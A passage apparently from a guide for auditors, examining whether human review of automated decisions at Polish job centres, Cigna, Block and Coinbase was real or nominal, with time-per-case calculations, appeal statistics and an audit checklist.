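The national figure also combined very different offices. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska likewise concluded in *How Context Matters* (2025) that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all affected whether staff could oversee the system. Some clerks adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's wishes. If they did this by choosing different answers from the list, the computer would have produced the result the clerks wanted and the log would have recorded agreement. An auditor should therefore ask for changes to the inputs as well as overrides, and compare offices before averaging them.

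The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018. The court objected to the legal basis for the data the system used, so its ruling doesn't settle whether the clerks' review worked.

### Were there enough minutes?

An auditor can check whether real review was possible with only a staff rota and a count of cases:

> minutes available per case = reviewers × minutes each spends on the queue / cases decided

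If the result is less than a real review takes, some cases didn't get one. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the same condition as an inequality: the reviewers' total time must be at least the number of items multiplied by the review time for each. When they have less time than that, reviewers either skip some items or give each one less attention. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut examiners' hours per application were followed by less searching, more approvals and patents less likely to be valid.

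The bank's six reviewers spend a combined 2,880 minutes a day on the queue and decide at most 480 cases, so they have at least six minutes per case. A review takes about four and a half minutes, including the extra tasks in their redesigned job, so they have enough time and pass the check.

The auditor should do the same calculation for each hour, because a daily average can hide hours when reviewers had too little time. Suppose the original five reviewers, who need four minutes a case, get 60 cases an hour for six hours and 120 an hour for the other two, and according to their log they decided every case in the hour it arrived. In the two busy hours they had only two and a half minutes a case, even though the average over the day's 600 cases was exactly the four minutes they need.

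The estimate of how long a real review takes shouldn't come only from the operator, because a low enough estimate makes any queue look feasible. The auditor can work through 20 past cases herself, opening every document that the procedure requires, or time the reviews in which staff caught seeded errors. Passing the check shows only that reviewers had enough time, which they may have spent on something else.

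### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the best-known failure of this check, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay for tests and treatments. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas spending two minutes on each request would have taken 10,000 hours.

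The system, called PXDX, was a list of which procedures Cigna accepted for which diagnoses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. According to former employees, the doctors never saw the patients' records.

The result holds without the 1.2-second figure. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a Cigna scorecard. If she had spent 40 eight-hour days only on these claims, she would have had nine and a half seconds for each. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed doctors how fast they had cleared their cases.

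Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It declined to give more detail and didn't answer questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reports that members have since sued the company in California for failing to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

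Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, gave a different defence, saying that the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. He may be right about many of them, but his argument supports trusting the list and gives no reason to count the reviewing doctor's signature as a second check.

Some of the usual measures would have looked excellent at Cigna. A doctor who can clear 50 cases in ten seconds has no backlog and misses no deadlines, and every refusal has a qualified person's name on it. To tell whether doctors were actually reviewing cases, an auditor would have needed the time spent on each one, or a record of whether anyone opened the file.

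She should also separate approvals from refusals. The ICO describes hiring managers who weigh up successful candidates properly but reject others with a click because of a low automated score. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 50 successful candidates and two seconds on each of 950 rejected ones, the average is about 32 seconds, which is far from the time spent on a candidate in either group.

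### Backlogs at Block and Coinbase

Block's backlog of transaction alerts reached 169,000 in 2020, and anyone who checked the age of the oldest case would have noticed it. The company's own procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that in 2021 and 2022 investigations started an average of 70 days after the alert, and that some reports reached the authorities more than a year after it. The 70-day average understates the delay because it leaves out every alert that nobody has started to investigate, and those may be the oldest.

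The regulator blamed the backlog partly on Block's failure to predict how its growing customer base would affect alerts and staffing, and partly on new monitoring tools that produced more alerts. Hiring alone may not fix such a problem for long. In Naito's model, if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps them from falling behind for only 2.6 more years. An auditor should therefore compare the growth in referrals with the growth in staff, even if reviewers are keeping up today.

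Block also had a gap in its screening that measuring the backlog couldn't reveal. For Bitcoin transfers, its system used one vendor's estimate of the recipient's wallet's exposure to wallets linked to terrorism. It raised an alert only when this exposure passed 1%, and blocked a transfer automatically only when it passed 10%. Transfers below 1% never entered the queue for this reason, so clearing the queue wouldn't have caught them.

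By late 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, according to BakerHostetler's *US Crypto Exchange Consents To $100M DFS Settlement For AML Compliance Failures* (2023). It cleared the queue by bringing in over 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the alerts. An outside firm then checked about 73,000 alerts that three of the contractors had cleared, and more than half failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts in its sample.

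Anyone watching only the size of the backlog would have thought the problem was going away. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million* adds that the contractors had too little training and that Coinbase had no adequate way to audit their work. An alert might have failed a quality check because of poor notes rather than an overlooked crime, but either way Coinbase couldn't rely on its "closed" status. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

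Coinbase monitored each transaction after it happened, so even prompt review could have stopped only a customer's later transactions. Stopping those matters when a customer keeps moving suspicious money, but an auditor shouldn't credit such a queue with preventing the transaction that triggered the alert.

### People who never appeal

An appeal eventually corrected one of Cigna's refusals. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed he was deficient in vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

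Few people appeal. ProPublica found a company document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. If the estimate was accurate, at least 95% of the refusals would have stood even if every appeal had succeeded. An operator could report this as "95% of our decisions are never overturned", but that figure doesn't measure how many decisions were right.

The opposite mistake is to assume that appealed decisions are representative of all decisions. ProPublica reports figures cited by a member of Congress investigating Cigna. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These are different decisions from the PXDX ones. If we count every overturned refusal as an error, at least 16% of all refusals were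 wrong. Nobody tested the refusals that patients didn't appeal, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. It is probably well below 96%, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

Van Terheyden's first appeal also shows why the auditor should ask who decides appeals. If the second reviewer uses the same records and policy as the first, a low reversal rate may mean only that both reviewers make the same mistakes.

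Counting the errors that reviewers correct has a similar weakness. Naito points out that an institution responds to the errors it detects, while the number it misses can grow unnoticed. Suppose the number of wrong decisions in the bank's queue doubles from 84 to 168 a day, and the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. Reviewers still correct 50 errors a day, so that line on the manager's chart stays flat. Only the random sample would reveal that the errors they miss have risen from 34 to 118 a day.

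### Which link failed

| Case | AI or rules | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Rules: a list matching procedures to diagnoses | Doctors signed without opening the file, so they had no chance to detect an error |
| Polish job centres | Rules: a points score | Clerks lacked time to detect errors and feared the consequences of correcting them |
| Block | Fixed thresholds for the Bitcoin alerts described above; the regulator doesn't describe the other monitoring tools as AI | Analysts opened alerts too late, and the thresholds kept some transfers out of the queue |
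| Coinbase | Monitoring software that neither law firm describes as AI | Reviewers fell behind, then contractors cleared alerts badly |

None of these systems is clearly an AI, so the cases are weak evidence about how people respond to a persuasive model. They are better evidence about time, staffing and authority, because a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds will miss the errors whether the refusals came from a list or a neural network.

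### Judging someone else's claim

An auditor judging an unfamiliar queue should start with the records that are easy to get and could quickly disprove the safety claim. She should choose the month herself and ask for raw logs, since a summary may already contain the averages described above. If the operator refuses to provide a record, she should call the claim unproven rather than false.

1. **The written claim, with the referral rule, the deadline and the default action.** If the claim contains no number that could turn out to be wrong, the operator hasn't made a testable safety claim, and she can stop.
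2. **The time at which each case was referred, opened and decided, and at which the decision took effect.** Every referred case should be decided by a reviewer, decided by default or still waiting. If the totals don't add up, the log can't support a verdict. If nearly all corrections come after the deadline, the queue is absorbing.
3. **Staff rotas and the number of cases in each hour.** If reviewers had two minutes per case and needed four, at most half of the cases got a full review. For the rest, review was nominal.
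4. **A record of what reviewers opened before deciding, with approvals and refusals shown separately.** If they signed in batches or never opened the evidence, review was nominal even if they had plenty of time. Cigna's process, as its former doctors describe it, would fail here.
5. **Fifty overrides, chosen at random and traced through the payment system.** If the money usually went out anyway, the queue is absorbing. If all 50 took effect, up to 6% of overrides could still be failing.
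6. **Investigated random samples of referred and unreferred cases, and the results of seeded-error tests.** These allow her to calculate the share of errors that reviewers stop and subtract the ones they add. If the result meets the claim, the queue is governing. If it is close to zero, the queue is absorbing. If the operator has no such data, the claim is unproven, however good the earlier answers were.
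7. **The same records for the busiest hours of the year.** If the queue meets the claim at 60 cases an hour and fails at 90, she can accept the claim for 60 and should reject it for 90. Between those volumes, the operator still has to test it.
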